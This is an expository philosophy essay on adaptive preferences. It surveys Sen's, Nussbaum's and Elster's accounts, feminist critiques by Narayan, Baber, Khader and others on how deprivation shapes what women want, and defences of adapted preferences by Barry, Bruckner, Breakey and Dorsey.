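If poor people adapt as Sen describes, their satisfaction should drop when they become poor and then recover while they remain poor. Clark, d'Ambrosio and Ghislandi (2016), in *Adaptation to Poverty in Long-Run Panel Data*, looked for this pattern using repeated surveys of almost 54,000 people in Germany, conducted between 1985 and 2012. Life satisfaction was lower when people were poor, and lower still when their poverty was deeper. It showed little sign of recovering during a spell of poverty. They found no particular cause of becoming poor that explained the lack of adaptation.

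This is good evidence against the idea that people generally get used to being poor. It also suggests that satisfaction surveys pick up a good deal of poverty, and that a government would lose information by ignoring them. It bears less on Sen's main cases. People who become poor in a rich country can usually remember being better off, and have neighbours who still are. Someone who has been poor since birth has no level of satisfaction from before she was poor to compare with her later answers, so tracking them over time would not show whether she was reporting more contentment than she would if she had known anything else.

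Deprivation may affect aspirations differently from satisfaction. In LibreTexts, Robeyns describes Tania Burchardt's analysis of the 1970 British Cohort Study, which follows people born in Britain in a single week. Among those who could formulate goals for themselves, background and experience affected what they aspired to. This fits Sen's claim about desires better than the German results fit his claim about contentment. The two findings are compatible, because a person can aim low and still be dissatisfied with what she gets.

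But a difference in aspirations between rich and poor children doesn't show that the poor children have adapted in Sen's sense. They may have seen fewer careers, or correctly judged that their chances were worse. Robeyns also cites David Clark, who reviewed the question in development studies in 2009 and found that the evidence gave the adaptation argument only limited support and was not always easy to interpret. Sen's argument against relying on satisfaction would hold even if adaptation were uncommon, as long as satisfaction misled us about the most deprived people. But anyone who says that a particular group has adapted needs evidence about that group.

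### Vasanti, Jayamma and the villagers

Nussbaum gives some evidence of this kind from the lives of women in India. Vasanti stayed with an abusive husband for years. She thought the abuse was painful and bad, but seems to have believed that women had to put up with it. She eventually left him, and now helps other battered women report their cases to the police. Jayamma worked at a brick kiln that paid women less than men for heavier work and denied them promotion. Her husband spent his earnings on himself, leaving her to support the children and do all the housework. She did not protest. Nussbaum thinks she had no sense of being wronged, though she may instead have seen no use in protesting.

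The third case is a village in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, where the women were severely malnourished and had no reliable supply of clean water. Before a government programme to raise their awareness, they apparently felt no anger about this and did not think of themselves as malnourished. Afterwards they protested to the local government, asking for clean water, electricity and a health visitor. They also washed more often and protected their food from flies. When Nussbaum asked what the biggest change had been, they said they were cleaner now.

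The programme made the villagers more discontented, so a government that judged it by their contentment might have concluded, at least until the water arrived, that it had done harm. Nussbaum thinks the women had to learn both that their situation was bad and that they had a right to a better one. Vasanti's adaptation was the shallowest of the three because she already knew her situation was bad. She wanted the violence to end, but she lacked the idea that her husband was violating her rights.

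These cases make lifelong adaptation more plausible than the survey of widows does, because we know something about what the women thought and how it changed. But Nussbaum spoke to the villagers after the programme had taught them to see their former life as unacceptable, and this may have affected how they remembered it.

### Which adjustments do harm

As a child, Nussbaum wanted to be the best opera singer in the world. Like most people with such ambitions, she adjusted to what she could do. A man who stops wanting to play professional basketball because he is five feet four has done the same, although she notes that Muggsy Bogues was no taller and played for the Charlotte Hornets. Like the child who wanted to fly, these people stopped wanting what they couldn't have, and nobody thinks their ambitions need to be restored.

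Nussbaum concludes that no description of how the preferences formed will separate these cases from Jayamma's. Jayamma adjusted to going without something that people have a right to, and the singer did not. This distinction requires an account of what people are entitled to, which Nussbaum supplies with a list of central capabilities. Elster had suggested measuring people's autonomy by how many things they want to do but are not free to do. Nussbaum thinks it matters more whether they want the things that human beings have a right to.

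Nussbaum supports this with an example from SEWA, an organization of self-employed women in India. Poor women who watched videos of other poor women working as health workers gained the confidence to try such things themselves. But women can also learn from videos to stay indoors all day or to believe that they exist to be abused, and that would change their preferences too. Nussbaum doubts that any purely formal test could distinguish the good change from the bad one. We approve of the SEWA videos because we already think self-respect and economic independence are good.

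A critic could reply that the SEWA videos showed something true, that women like the viewers could do this work, while the others would teach something false. This seems right, and it would explain part of the difference without a list of entitlements. But it would not so easily explain the case of Jayamma, who knew that the kiln paid men more and may have been right that nothing she said would change it.

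### The role left for desire

Nussbaum places her view between two extremes. Subjective welfarism is the view that social choice should be based on adding up people's existing preferences, all counted equally. What she calls platonism (she is unsure whether Plato held it) is the view that people's desires are irrelevant to what is good or just. Welfarists want to respect people and are reluctant to impose anything on them, but they would have to say that the villagers did not need clean water as long as they didn't ask for it. Platonists can criticize an unjust society but care too little about what the villagers have learned from their own lives.

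Few economists accept every preference as it stands. Christopher Bliss, for example, grants that people in a poor country may not realize how unhealthy they are, and that an expert can correct them. Nussbaum thinks the more ambitious corrections, including the philosopher Richard Brandt's, rely on values that their proponents claim to do without. Richard Posner, a legal scholar who had long judged laws by how well they satisfied preferences, eventually decided that this approach was "a potential menace to basic liberties".

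The legal theorist Cass Sunstein gives another reason not to treat preferences as the foundation. People tend to value an object more when they own it than when they could buy it, so the laws that determine who owns what also affect what people want. Those laws can't be justified simply by pointing to the wants they helped produce.

In Nussbaum's account, desire still helps us discover what belongs on the list and gives limited support to what is already there. The philosopher Thomas Scanlon thinks even this gives desire too much weight. On his view, satisfying a desire matters only if it brings pleasure or the desire points to something independently worth having, and in either case we could explain why it matters without mentioning the desire. Nussbaum answers that people are active beings who strive for things, and that respecting them means giving some weight to what they desire.

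So the fact that the women in Andhra Pradesh welcomed the changes and would not choose to go back counts in favour of the programme, while their earlier silence counts for much less. Giving their later view more weight is defensible if they now know both ways of living, though they may also have got used to the new one, as Elster's farm worker might get used to the city. Nussbaum need not rely heavily on their approval because she thinks malnutrition is bad in itself, whether or not anyone minds it.

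### Mill on the subjection of women

John Stuart Mill had made a similar argument in *The Subjection of Women* (1869). He thought that men and women had grown used to being superior and inferior, as feudal lords and vassals had, but that men, unlike lords, wanted the woman closest to them to be "not a forced slave but a willing one". Men had therefore, he argued, used education to teach women from their earliest years that the ideal woman was submissive. Mill thought this training even shaped sexual attraction, so that men found submissiveness attractive and women believed they had to be submissive to attract men.

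If Mill is right, women's acceptance of their position resulted partly from manipulation. Elster doubted that rulers could deliberately shape their subjects' desires, but husbands and parents have far more opportunity to do so. Mill's explanation also differs from Sen's. Someone who has lowered her hopes to avoid disappointment may raise them when her prospects improve, but someone who has learned that wanting more would make her a bad woman may not.

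Mill was a utilitarian, but as Nussbaum reads him, he also relied on ideas of liberty and equality to criticize the position of women who were content with it. He believed that people who had tried both liberty and its absence would prefer liberty, and he thought of happiness as the development of human powers, which wither if people don't use them. He could therefore say, without ignoring desire, that a contented wife had lost something, because he expected her to want her liberty once she had experienced it. But this is a prediction, and some women might try both and prefer the old arrangement.

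### Whether the list begs the question

Nussbaum's list includes things that many women have not wanted for themselves. A critic can say that her argument is circular, because she considers Jayamma's preference defective on the grounds that equal treatment is on the list, and equal treatment is on the list because she thinks it is important. She acknowledges that people often accuse feminists who argue this way of being undemocratic, and ask who they are to tell real women what is good for them.

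Nussbaum's main reply is that governments should secure capabilities and leave people free not to use them. The labourer would have a clinic, and nobody would make her go. This is a good answer to the charge of paternalism, because the labourer keeps the choice she had and gains another. It also limits the harm if Nussbaum is wrong about what the labourer needs, because the labourer can ignore the clinic. But it doesn't show that Nussbaum's list of capabilities is right, and a village that would rather have a road may object to paying for a clinic.

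Nussbaum has to defend the list itself with her separate argument about what a decent human life requires and her claim that informed people would largely want the same things. This defense is less circular than the critic suggests, since the argument for including health doesn't depend on calling anyone's preferences adaptive. But it won't persuade someone who rejects her view of a decent life. She can fairly say that her opponents have the same problem. The economist John Harsanyi held that a person's own wants are the ultimate test of what is good for them, but he excluded sadism, envy and malice from social choice, and he needed a moral view to do so.

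Leaving people free not to use a capability also brings back the original problem. Burchardt found that among sixteen-year-olds who were able to stay in full-time education, past deprivation and experience of inequality strongly influenced whether they did. As Robeyns explains in LibreTexts, a capability theorist would normally treat leaving school as the student's own choice and respect it. Burchardt considered the pattern unjust because the choices depended so systematically on earlier disadvantage. Some students who left may have needed the wages, which would have made staying on less of a real option than it looked. For the others, Nussbaum could say that a real choice requires critical reflection, but she admits that many people do not reason about their lives in this way. She must then either defer to preferences that deprivation may have shaped or find some way of deciding which students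 have reflected enough.

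## The objection that the label misjudges deprived women

Deciding whether a woman has reflected enough on her life requires judging what she thinks, and the people who judge poor women often live far away and know little about their options. Several feminist philosophers think theorists of adaptive preference have misjudged these women. Nussbaum took Jayamma's silence about her wages as a sign that she had no sense of being wronged. Nussbaum's critics think Jayamma may have stayed silent only because she didn't think she could get more.

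In *Minds of Their Own*, Narayan (2002) argues that Western writers tend to imagine women in other cultures in one of two ways. The "prisoner of patriarchy" wears a veil only because someone forces her to. The "dupe of patriarchy" wears it gladly because she accepts everything her culture teaches about women. Narayan thinks most real women are neither, and that calling their preferences adaptive can be a way of treating them as dupes.

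### What the Pirzada women said about the veil

Her main example is the Pirzada, a Sufi Muslim community in India. The women live in relative seclusion at home, a practice known as purdah, and wear a burqa in public. They often complain that the burqa makes them giddy and faint in hot weather and that they trip into drains because they can't see properly, and they joke that it makes them look like water buffaloes. They also know that purdah has limited their education, their visits to relatives and their knowledge of what goes on around them, and they call themselves "frogs in a well".

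They also have reasons for keeping the burqa. Many regard it as part of who they are, and would feel more uncomfortable without it than they do wearing it in the heat. Some like being able to wear it over their old housework clothes when they go out in a hurry. Others tell their husbands they are going to the bazaar and then go to the cinema with a friend, knowing their husbands won't recognize them in the street. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*, the women also see veiling as a sign of modesty and of higher standing than other Muslim women.

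Narayan describes this as choosing a "bundle of elements". A Pirzada woman may want the respect and not the heat, but she can't have one without the other. People often make choices like this, for instance when they take a job for the salary and put up with the commute. Narayan also suggests that people may see their situation more clearly when the oppression is blatant than when it is subtle. Some women she knew in India gave in to strong pressure to accept arranged marriages, and she thinks they had a realistic idea of what they were agreeing to and why.

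These women are clearly not dupes, but their comments are better evidence of how well they understand the veil's costs than of why they value its benefits. When veiling raises a woman's standing, it does so partly because her neighbours look down on women who don't veil, and she may have learned to look down on them too. A sociologist writing in The Society Pages has a similar worry about research on Muslim converts in the United States. Descriptions of veiling as a free choice fit the converts the sociologist interviewed, but left out how religious teaching pushed women to accept unequal treatment as God's will.

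### Poverty and other people's cultures

In *Saving Amina*, Jaggar (2005) argues that Western philosophers are mistaken to explain poor women's hardship mainly by the women's cultures. She grants that this explanation may be partly true, but says it leaves out a global economic order, dominated by Western countries, that helps to keep these women poor and therefore more vulnerable to unjust customs. She suggests that Westerners should perhaps begin by asking why so many countries are so poor and how their own countries contribute to this.

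Her title refers to Amina Lawal, a divorced Nigerian woman whom a court sentenced to death by stoning for having a child outside marriage. In 2003 more than five million people signed an online petition on her behalf. Nigerian groups defending her asked people to stop, because the petition was putting Lawal in danger and wrongly claimed that her execution was imminent. Narayan (2019), in *Sisterhood and “Doing Good”*, adds that Nigerian groups had won seven or eight similar appeals in the previous three years using Islamic law. She also points out that hardly anyone asks people in poor countries to sign petitions about abused women in the West.

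Lawal was fighting her sentence, so she had not adapted to it. Her case shows how confidently outsiders can act while knowing little about what local people are already doing, but it doesn't show that adaptation is rare. People in a village kept poor by trade policy may lower their hopes just as much as if custom kept them poor. Jaggar's argument therefore bears more on what outsiders should do about deprivation than on whether deprivation changes what people want.

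### Choosing the best of a bad set

Baber (2017), in *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?*, argues that the women in Nussbaum's stories probably never had adaptive preferences. Jayamma, who works at a kiln, would take a better job if anyone offered her one, but she doesn't expect this because she has seen how things go for women like her. Baber thinks Jayamma's first choice would be a better job, her second would be her present job without wasting energy on anger, and her third would be the same job with the anger. Since she can't have her first choice, she takes her second.

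Vasanti's case is similar. She would most like a home without beatings, but she prefers a home with occasional beatings to being safe and homeless. She stayed with her husband because she believed she would be homeless if she left. She left when she found that her own family would take her back. Nussbaum herself wonders whether "preference" is the right word for Vasanti's willingness to put up with abuse.

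We can learn little from a choice when the best options are missing. In an invented example, Asha and Meena are looking for work and rank four possible jobs as follows.

| Job | Daily pay | Conditions | Asha's ranking | Meena's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 rupees | Safe | 1st | 2nd |
| B | 200 rupees | Safe | 2nd | 3rd |
| C | 200 rupees | Dangerous | 3rd | 1st |
| D | 100 rupees | Safe | 4th | 4th |

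If all four jobs were open, Asha would take A and Meena would take C. But if no employer will give A or B to a woman, both take C. Asha does mind danger, since she would choose B over C at the same pay, but someone who saw only that both women took C might conclude that neither does. From their choosing C over D, we can infer only that D is not their favourite, not which of the other three they would choose if they could have any of the four.

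Asha has made a constrained choice, and her preferences would be the same if she could choose any job. Meena might have an adaptive preference. Perhaps she has done dangerous work for so long, with no alternative, that she now thinks safe jobs are for weaker people. An employer who defends his hiring policy by saying that women like job C would be wrong about Asha but right about Meena, though his policy may be the reason she likes it.

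Baber thinks Asha's situation is common among poor women and Meena's is rare. She also thinks people can stop desiring something and still prefer it. When she diets, she stops craving cheese, but she would still eat it if it weren't fattening. By "preference" she means what a person would choose after proper thought and with all the relevant information. On this definition the fox preferred the grapes all along, and a utilitarian can say that the fox lost something when he couldn't have them. The same goes for the villagers in Andhra Pradesh, who preferred clean water even before they asked for it.

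This is an attractive way to defend utilitarianism, but it depends largely on what counts as a preference. Elster and Baber could agree about everything the fox felt and did, and Elster would still say that the fox's preference changed. Baber also makes the factual claim that deprived people rarely come to favour their deprivation. She contrasts them with the hostages in a 1973 Stockholm bank robbery, some of whom became attached to their captors. One begged the prime minister to let her leave with them. Baber doubts that the villagers ever felt this way about dirty water, and she is probably right.

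It is harder to be sure about norms, such as the belief that a husband may beat his wife. In one survey Baber cites, 96 percent of women in Rwanda said this could be justified. She suspects that many women who answer such questions are describing the local rules rather than their own opinion, because they have never heard of any other rules. In Nigeria, the share of women who accepted the practice fell from 44 percent in 2003 to 21 percent in 2013, and education and household wealth were the most consistent predictors of rejecting it. Baber takes this as a sign that women learned how other people live. But the figures would look the same if many women had sincerely believed that disobedient wives deserved a beating and fewer believed it ten years later.

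In many of the countries, women with paid work were at least as likely as other women to say that wife-beating could be justified, which suggests that having some money of their own does little to change this belief. *When Microcredit Doesn't Empower Poor Women* argues that neither Nussbaum nor Baber satisfactorily explains why some women still prefer a subordinate position after receiving microcredit (small loans for poor people). These women look more like Meena than Asha, although a small loan may not be enough to make independence a real option.

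### When oppression affects what people want

In *Oppression by Choice*, Ann Cudd (1994) responds to Michael Levin's argument that sex roles are not oppressive if they result from what men and women prefer. She argues that a person can choose rationally and still act under coercion, as someone does who hands a mugger their wallet. In her view, coercion depends on whether the person lacks a choice that she morally ought to have. By this standard, the employers coerce Asha if she has a right to compete for jobs A and B, even if it is sensible for her to take C.

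In that paper Cudd accepted that ideology partly explains women's oppression. But she thought it disrespectful to give only that explanation, because it makes women look like mere victims rather than survivors who have had to make hard choices. In later work quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she wrote about "deformed desires", where oppressed people "come to desire that which is oppressive to them".

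The encyclopedia's example is an eighteen-year-old college student who does well in her studies and has many friends, but regularly feels bad about herself because she doesn't have "the right look". She spends a lot of time and money on her hair, make-up and body. Baber's explanation seems to fit her less well than it fits Jayamma, since she has plenty of other things to do with her time and money. She may face social penalties if she stops, but that wouldn't explain why she thinks less of herself. The example also makes the idea of adaptive preferences less insulting to poor women, because it applies the idea to rich women too.

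Lee (2022), in *Normative Competence, Autonomy, and Oppression*, reports Natalie Stoljar's view that people who have internalized oppressive norms lack "normative competence", which requires true beliefs and critical reflection. On this view, the student's desire for beauty treatments is not autonomous, even if she fully endorses it, because it rests on the false belief that her worth depends on her looks. But most of us probably have some false beliefs about what matters, and we disagree about which ones are false. A secular feminist and a devout Pirzada woman may each think the other is mistaken about modesty.

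Narayan's standard for autonomy is much less demanding. She counts a choice as autonomous if the person is an adult with no serious cognitive or emotional impairment and nobody literally coerces her. A choice made under heavy social pressure still counts, even if it was the person's only morally acceptable option. Narayan proposes this standard for deciding when the state may use force. She opposes laws against veiling, and asks her readers to imagine police officers chasing women who wear make-up and manhandling them while scrubbing their faces.

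The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy grants that a thin standard may be suitable for limiting what the state can do, but objects that it overlooks what gender norms do to people's ability to choose. These positions are compatible, because a woman whose desire falls short of Stoljar's standard still has a right to be left alone by the police. But Narayan has a practical reason to worry, because officials who hear that a woman's choice is not autonomous may feel free to ignore it.

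In *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy*, Khader (2020) raises a related problem for the view that people are autonomous only if their social conditions meet some moral standard. On this view, oppressed women lack autonomy however well they reason. If autonomy is also what protects people from paternalism, these women lose that protection because other people have wronged them.

### Khader's definition and her advice to outsiders

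Serene Khader wants to keep the concept of adaptive preference without implying that the people who have such preferences are irrational. Cudd reviewed her 2011 book on the subject in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*. Khader's term is "inappropriately adaptive preferences", and she defines them by three conditions:

- The preferences are "inconsistent with basic flourishing".
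- People form them "under conditions nonconducive to basic flourishing".
- We believe that people "might be persuaded to transform" them upon "normative scrutiny of their preferences" and exposure to "conditions more conducive to flourishing".

Unlike Elster, Khader doesn't require the process to be unconscious or irrational. She also avoids saying that bad conditions cause the preference, because she thinks this would make people sound like mere victims. Her definition excludes the child who gives up wanting to fly, since nobody needs to fly to flourish.

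Khader argues that adaptive preferences are not in themselves failures of autonomy. A woman who eats last and least may have thought carefully about the custom and may endorse it. An aid worker who decides that she lacks autonomy locates the problem in her attitudes, and may try to improve her thinking when she needs more food. Khader also thinks that such women seldom undervalue themselves in every part of their lives. The same woman might fight hard for her wages, and an aid worker could build on that.

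Cudd objects in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews that, although telling women to abandon their values may be harmful, it doesn't follow that they hold those values autonomously. This seems a fair criticism of the argument, though perhaps not of the definition. An aid agency can decide where help is needed by looking at harm, without a theory of autonomy.

Khader also describes three mistakes that outsiders make. They assume that a woman who makes the best of a bad situation prefers that situation to any other. They miss trade-offs, as when a woman has unprotected sex with her husband despite the risk of HIV because she depends on him for money and physical safety. And they mistake an unfamiliar way of flourishing for deprivation. *Adaptive Preference Tradeoffs* discusses a mother who marries off her daughter because she can't feed her, and argues that clear cases of forced trade-offs like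 this are not adaptive preferences.

Such mistakes can be harmful. An essay in The Philosopher discusses programmes that try to stop girls from leaving school early. If the organizers don't ask the girls why they leave, they may not find out that the girls face violence at school, or that marriage offers more economic security than an education. The organizers can also make things worse, for instance by denying microcredit to girls who have left.

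Khader's remedy is to deliberate with people before intervening. Outsiders start with an intentionally vague and minimal idea of flourishing, then work out with the people concerned what it would mean for them and what stands in their way. Khader admits that some people don't want to flourish, and that these cases are difficult for her approach. It is also a problem that the outsiders usually control the money. Villagers who badly need a well have a good reason to agree with whatever the agency funding it says about women's education.

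### Criticizing the options instead of the women

Rosa Terlazzo agrees that adaptive preferences involve a lack of autonomy, but she judges autonomy by the options a person has had. On her account, a woman's preference is not adaptive if she has had valuable alternatives and still holds it after reflecting on them, even if outsiders think little of it. Terlazzo can therefore say that a particular woman's circumstances have left her with too little autonomy without implying that nobody could autonomously choose to live as she does. Someone still has to decide which alternatives are valuable, but telling a woman that she had poor options is probably less insulting than telling her that she has poor judgment.

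Jessica Begon distinguishes two meanings of "adaptive", partly in response to worries about how capability theorists treat disabled people. A preference may be a bad guide to what is good for the person, or to what society owes her. The labourer's contentment might be a good guide to how her life is going but a bad guide to whether she should have a clinic. This distinction avoids the insult most completely, but like Nussbaum's view, it depends on a theory of what people have a claim to.

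### What an aid agency should do about purdah

Suppose an aid agency has money for one project with the Pirzada women, and its staff dislike purdah. It is fairly clear what most of these philosophers would recommend.

Narayan would have the agency pay for education and jobs, help women whose relatives use force, and stay out of any campaign to ban the burqa. Baber would also want it to create opportunities and tell women about them. Begon could support a school whether or not the women say they miss having one. Khader would have the agency's staff talk to the women first. The staff might learn that the burqa is a nuisance but that the lack of schooling does real harm, and they could then leave the burqa alone. Jaggar might think the agency would do more good by spending the money at home to change its own government's economic policies.

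Most of this advice would result in a school, but the philosophers would disagree about what to do if few women enrolled. Baber would suspect that the school was not a real option, perhaps because the women's families would punish them for attending. Cudd would consider the same possibility, and would also ask who benefits from keeping the women dependent. Stoljar might suspect that the women had come to believe that respectable women stay at home, and could recommend discussion groups to examine that belief. Terlazzo would respect the decision of any woman who had a real chance to attend and had seriously considered it. Narayan would be reluctant to second-guess any of the women, and Khader would send the staff back to ask them about their decisions.

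### What more evidence could settle

Some of this disagreement is about facts. Nussbaum and Baber disagree about what Jayamma thought, and someone could have asked her whether she thought her wages were unfair and whether she wanted a better job. *Adaptive Preferences: An Empirical Investigation of Feminist Perspectives* reports a survey about a woman who endures domestic violence, and finds that people often attribute adaptive attitudes to her. But the survey asked onlookers, so it doesn't show what women in her position think.

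*Adaptive preferences in medicine*, a 2026 article, argues that clinicians should try to understand how a patient's preference came to make sense to her long before she arrived at the clinic, rather than evaluate it in isolation. This approach is close to Narayan's treatment of the Pirzada women, and it would probably prevent some of the mistakes Khader describes. But a doctor who understands why her patient refuses treatment still has to decide how hard to press her to accept it.

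Even if interviews revealed everything a Pirzada woman thinks, Narayan and Stoljar could still disagree about whether her choice to veil is autonomous, because Stoljar holds that autonomy requires true beliefs about norms and Narayan doesn't.

Interviews would not settle who may judge, either. Narayan and Jaggar both criticize injustice to women in poor countries and are not relativists, but they object to outsiders who assume that recognizing an injustice gives them authority over the women who live with it. Baber's position is awkward because she defends poor women against the charge that their preferences are deformed, yet her definition of preference requires full information and so allows people to be mistaken about their own preferences. On that definition, Baber would have to believe a well-informed Pirzada woman who said she preferred purdah, but an outsider could tell a woman who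 had never known anything else that she didn't really prefer it.

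## The view that adapted preferences can be sound

Baber defended women like Jayamma by denying that their preferences had adapted. Other philosophers accept that preferences often adapt, but question whether that makes them less trustworthy. The political philosopher Brian Barry (2008) wrote in *Rationality and Want-Satisfaction* that "wants are not immaculately conceived". People in Mexico grow up liking enchiladas and people in India grow up liking curry, because people tend to like what they get. Nobody thinks they should distrust their tastes for that reason.

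Elster made an exception for wants that people have deliberately shaped. Barry replies that anyone who sets out to change her wants must already want to change them, and that this want came from somewhere too. A deliberate change can also rest on a mistake. Someone might train himself to like margarine because he wrongly thinks it is healthier than butter. Barry concludes that whether an adapted want is good depends on "its content and not its ancestry".

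He also thinks that lowering one's ambitions is usually sensible. A tone-deaf person is wise not to train as a musician, and can give up the idea without deciding that music is worthless.

### Satisfying the wants that people have

Barry himself claims only that, given the wants people have, it is better if one person's wants are more fully satisfied, as long as nobody else's are satisfied less. He does not say that people should acquire wants that are easier to satisfy. A football supporter wants his team to win, but it doesn't follow that he should switch to a team that wins more often.

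The thesis therefore applies only to comparisons between situations in which people want the same things. It doesn't settle whether Elster's contented pre-industrial villagers were better off than their frustrated grandchildren, since the two groups wanted different things. Barry accepts this gap and expects a fuller ethical theory to fill it.

He applies the thesis to a woman who, after many years of housework, enjoys nothing except keeping her house spotless. He thinks it is a pity that she wants so little, and he thinks she would be better off with wider interests. But nagging her to take up new goals might only make her miserable. As things are, it is good for her to be able to keep the house clean.

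This seems right about the woman, but it could be dangerous as a rule for sharing things out, because it might give little to people who have learned to want little. Barry answers that justice concerns rights, opportunities and resources, and that we can work out how to distribute these fairly without asking what people want. Employers who refuse to hire women are unjust even if no women apply. He also doubts that poor people often stop wanting material goods, since poorer people in Britain spend a larger share of their income on the national lottery, presumably because they can imagine what the money would do for them. But a British lottery player sees wealth every day, so this may not hold for the labourer, who may never have seen a clinic.

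### Bruckner's condition

Barry judges a want by its content. The philosopher Donald Bruckner instead considers an adaptive preference rational if the person who has it would endorse it on examining it, as Breakey (2010) reports in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*. She doesn't need to have actually examined it. Nor does she need to have acquired it autonomously, provided she could keep it autonomously, by identifying with it and with her reasons for holding it.

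Breakey gives the example of Amy, whose parents forced her to practise tennis relentlessly as a child because they hoped to make a fortune from her talent. She is now an adult, free of her parents, and she loves the game. Stopping her from playing would harm her, however badly her parents behaved.

Bruckner's condition also gives a plausible answer about careers ended by injury. Imagine a violinist who loses fine control of her left hand and has to leave her orchestra. Five years later she repairs violins, and she says she would rather do this than perform. She knows she would never have learned the trade if her hand had healed. But she likes working alone and finishing things, and she doesn't miss the touring. She stands by these reasons, so her preference is rational. A colleague with the same injury now says that orchestral music is pretentious. If he thought about it honestly, he would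 notice that he still loves concerts and says this mainly because he can no longer take part, and he would not endorse his new opinion.

The condition is harder to apply to someone whose standards have adapted along with her wants. Suppose the labourer's family taught her that a decent woman doesn't trouble doctors. When she examines her preference for going untreated, she endorses it because it fits her idea of decency. But her upbringing gave her both the preference and the standard she judges it by. If her family had taught her less thoroughly, she might still resent being ill, and she would be more likely to reject the preference. People who have adapted more completely therefore meet the condition more easily.

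Bruckner could require more searching reflection. He could ask the labourer to consider how she came by her preference, which would help if the influence on her was covert in Colburn's sense. But she may know exactly who taught her about decency and be grateful to them. He could instead require her to know what treatment is like. Bruckner acknowledges that some reflection is inadequate, since people can endorse muddled preferences, but he thinks requiring full information about the alternatives would be too demanding. He leaves open what would be enough.

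If he claimed only that the labourer has a reason to act on her preference, he could accept that she passes and is rational though badly off. But he also thinks that preferences that pass are worth pursuing, and this is harder to believe of a preference to go without treatment for a serious illness.

### Fitting desires to the world

Breakey's own defence draws on the Stoics and Epicureans, the two main schools of ethics in the Hellenistic period (roughly the last three centuries BC). Both held that happiness depends closely on having one's preferences fulfilled, and that it is therefore unwise to keep a preference that will probably never be fulfilled. Elster approved of deliberately adjusting one's desires in this way. Breakey thinks the adjustment can also be half-conscious, as when someone tells himself to get over a former lover, or even largely unconscious.

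He calls this Hellenistic adaptation and distinguishes it from several other changes. The labourer would be an example if she stopped wanting a clinic because the desire made her unhappy and got her nowhere. But she might still want one and believe that wanting it is wrong, or think that her wants don't matter because nothing she tried ever worked or because others taught her she was worthless. She might have decided without evidence, like the fox, that clinics do nobody any good. Or she might dwell on clinics' defects out of habit while secretly still wanting one, and drop the habit as soon as one opened. Breakey thinks Elster was mainly describing this habit, which would explain why his examples overshoot and are so easy to reverse.

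Breakey defends only Hellenistic adaptation. People who want what they can't have are disappointed when they fail and anxious while they wait. Wanting can also be unpleasant in itself, and it takes time and effort away from desires they could satisfy. A person who gives up desires they can't satisfy might lead a small life. Breakey answers this worry as the Stoics did, by saying that people should keep striving but find their satisfaction in acting well rather than in succeeding.

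He also thinks that Hellenistic adaptation can make people more autonomous. The Stoic Epictetus held that anyone who can give or withhold what you want is your master, so you escape his power by not wanting it. This is partly true, since a wife who no longer cares about the money her husband controls is harder to threaten. But she still can't spend it, so Berlin's worry about subjects conditioned to want less applies here too. *Adaptive preferences, self-expression and preference-based freedom rankings* discusses a similar problem for economists who measure the freedom in a set of options by how much the person values them.

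Breakey thinks many of the capability theorists' examples are not about changed preferences. Vasanti hated being beaten but accepted it as part of a woman's lot, so he considers her resigned. A utilitarian can count her hatred of the beatings and reject her belief that it didn't matter. This is a good answer about Vasanti, but it doesn't cover everyone Sen had in mind. Hellenistic adaptation starts with a desire that a person has tried and failed to satisfy, and people deprived since birth may never have had the desire.

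Breakey concedes to his opponents that the fox is irrational, as Elster argues, and that people can come to dislike what they can't have far more than is good for them. He also accepts that people can be wrong about what will make them happy. Epictetus described girls who noticed at fourteen that men valued them only for pleasure, and who then placed all their hopes in their looks. They didn't know what other kinds of happiness were open to them, or how soon this one would end.

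Breakey's main concession to Nussbaum concerns politics. He thinks an adaptive preference should carry weight in deciding what happens to the person who holds it, but is a poor guide to what opportunities other people should have. In a society that makes life hard for working women, a woman might reasonably decide she would rather not work. Her daughter may face different circumstances, so the mother's preference is no reason to close jobs to her. If the mother thinks work is wrong for all women whatever their circumstances, he says she has made the fox's mistake.

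He suggests that Nussbaum could use the limits of adaptation to help identify basic needs. People who have no control over their lives tend to become helpless instead of adapting, which suggests that everyone needs some control. By the same reasoning, the Germans whose satisfaction did not recover while they were poor may have lacked something they needed. But this method could identify only some needs, because the villagers in Andhra Pradesh would still have needed food even if they had got completely used to malnutrition.

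### Whether adaptation is a red herring

Dorsey goes further than Breakey. He argues that adaptation never explains what is wrong with a troubling preference, because some other consideration always does. One can reconstruct the argument as follows:

1. If adaptation itself made preferences defective, every adaptive preference would be defective.
2. Many adaptive preferences are fine, such as that of the child who stopped wanting to fly.
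3. In each troubling case, something else is wrong, such as harm, ignorance or injustice.
4. This would be just as wrong if the person had acquired the preference in some other way.
5. So adaptation does not explain what is wrong.

Nussbaum could accept most of this, since she finds Jayamma's preference troubling because of what Jayamma lacks. The first premise is questionable because adaptation might be a fault only when combined with something else, as a lit match is dangerous only near something that burns. The argument therefore depends heavily on the fourth premise, which we can test by comparing two people who differ only in whether they adapted.

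Imagine two sisters, Rekha and Sunita, who have the same lung disease, have read the same leaflet about the treatment, and prefer not to see a doctor. Rekha grew up in a village without a clinic and came to prefer doing without one. Sunita grew up with an aunt in a town with a good clinic but never liked doctors, and she still doesn't now that she is back in the village.

The disease will shorten both their lives by the same amount. If going untreated is bad for Rekha, it is equally bad for Sunita, and a doctor would be just as wrong to force treatment on either of them. Dorsey seems to be right on these points.

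But someone who wanted to know whether a clinic is worth having should give more weight to Sunita's preference. She formed it where she could have found out what the clinic was like, while Rekha would have come to prefer having none however good it was. A government that built no clinic could at least cite Sunita's preference in its defence, whereas citing Rekha's would be circular.

Dorsey could reply that Rekha's preference is poor evidence because it had nothing to do with what clinics are like. A preference copied from a fashionable neighbour would have the same fault. This reply is fair, and it means that adaptation is only one of several ways to form an uninformative preference. Knowing that a preference is adaptive is still useful, because it gives us a reason to doubt the preference as evidence, as we would doubt a witness who was standing behind a wall.

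Seena Eftekhari's reply to Dorsey, *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences*, ties the fault more closely to adaptation. The injured violinist can sensibly settle for something else, like the buyer who can't get the fuel-efficient car. Another violinist might reasonably keep trying to play because giving up would betray who she is. The mistake is to change one's view of what makes work good. Suppose the violinist's colleague used to say that the best thing about an orchestra was playing with other people, and now says that good musicians work alone. He changed his mind only because he can't play, not because he learned anything new about music.

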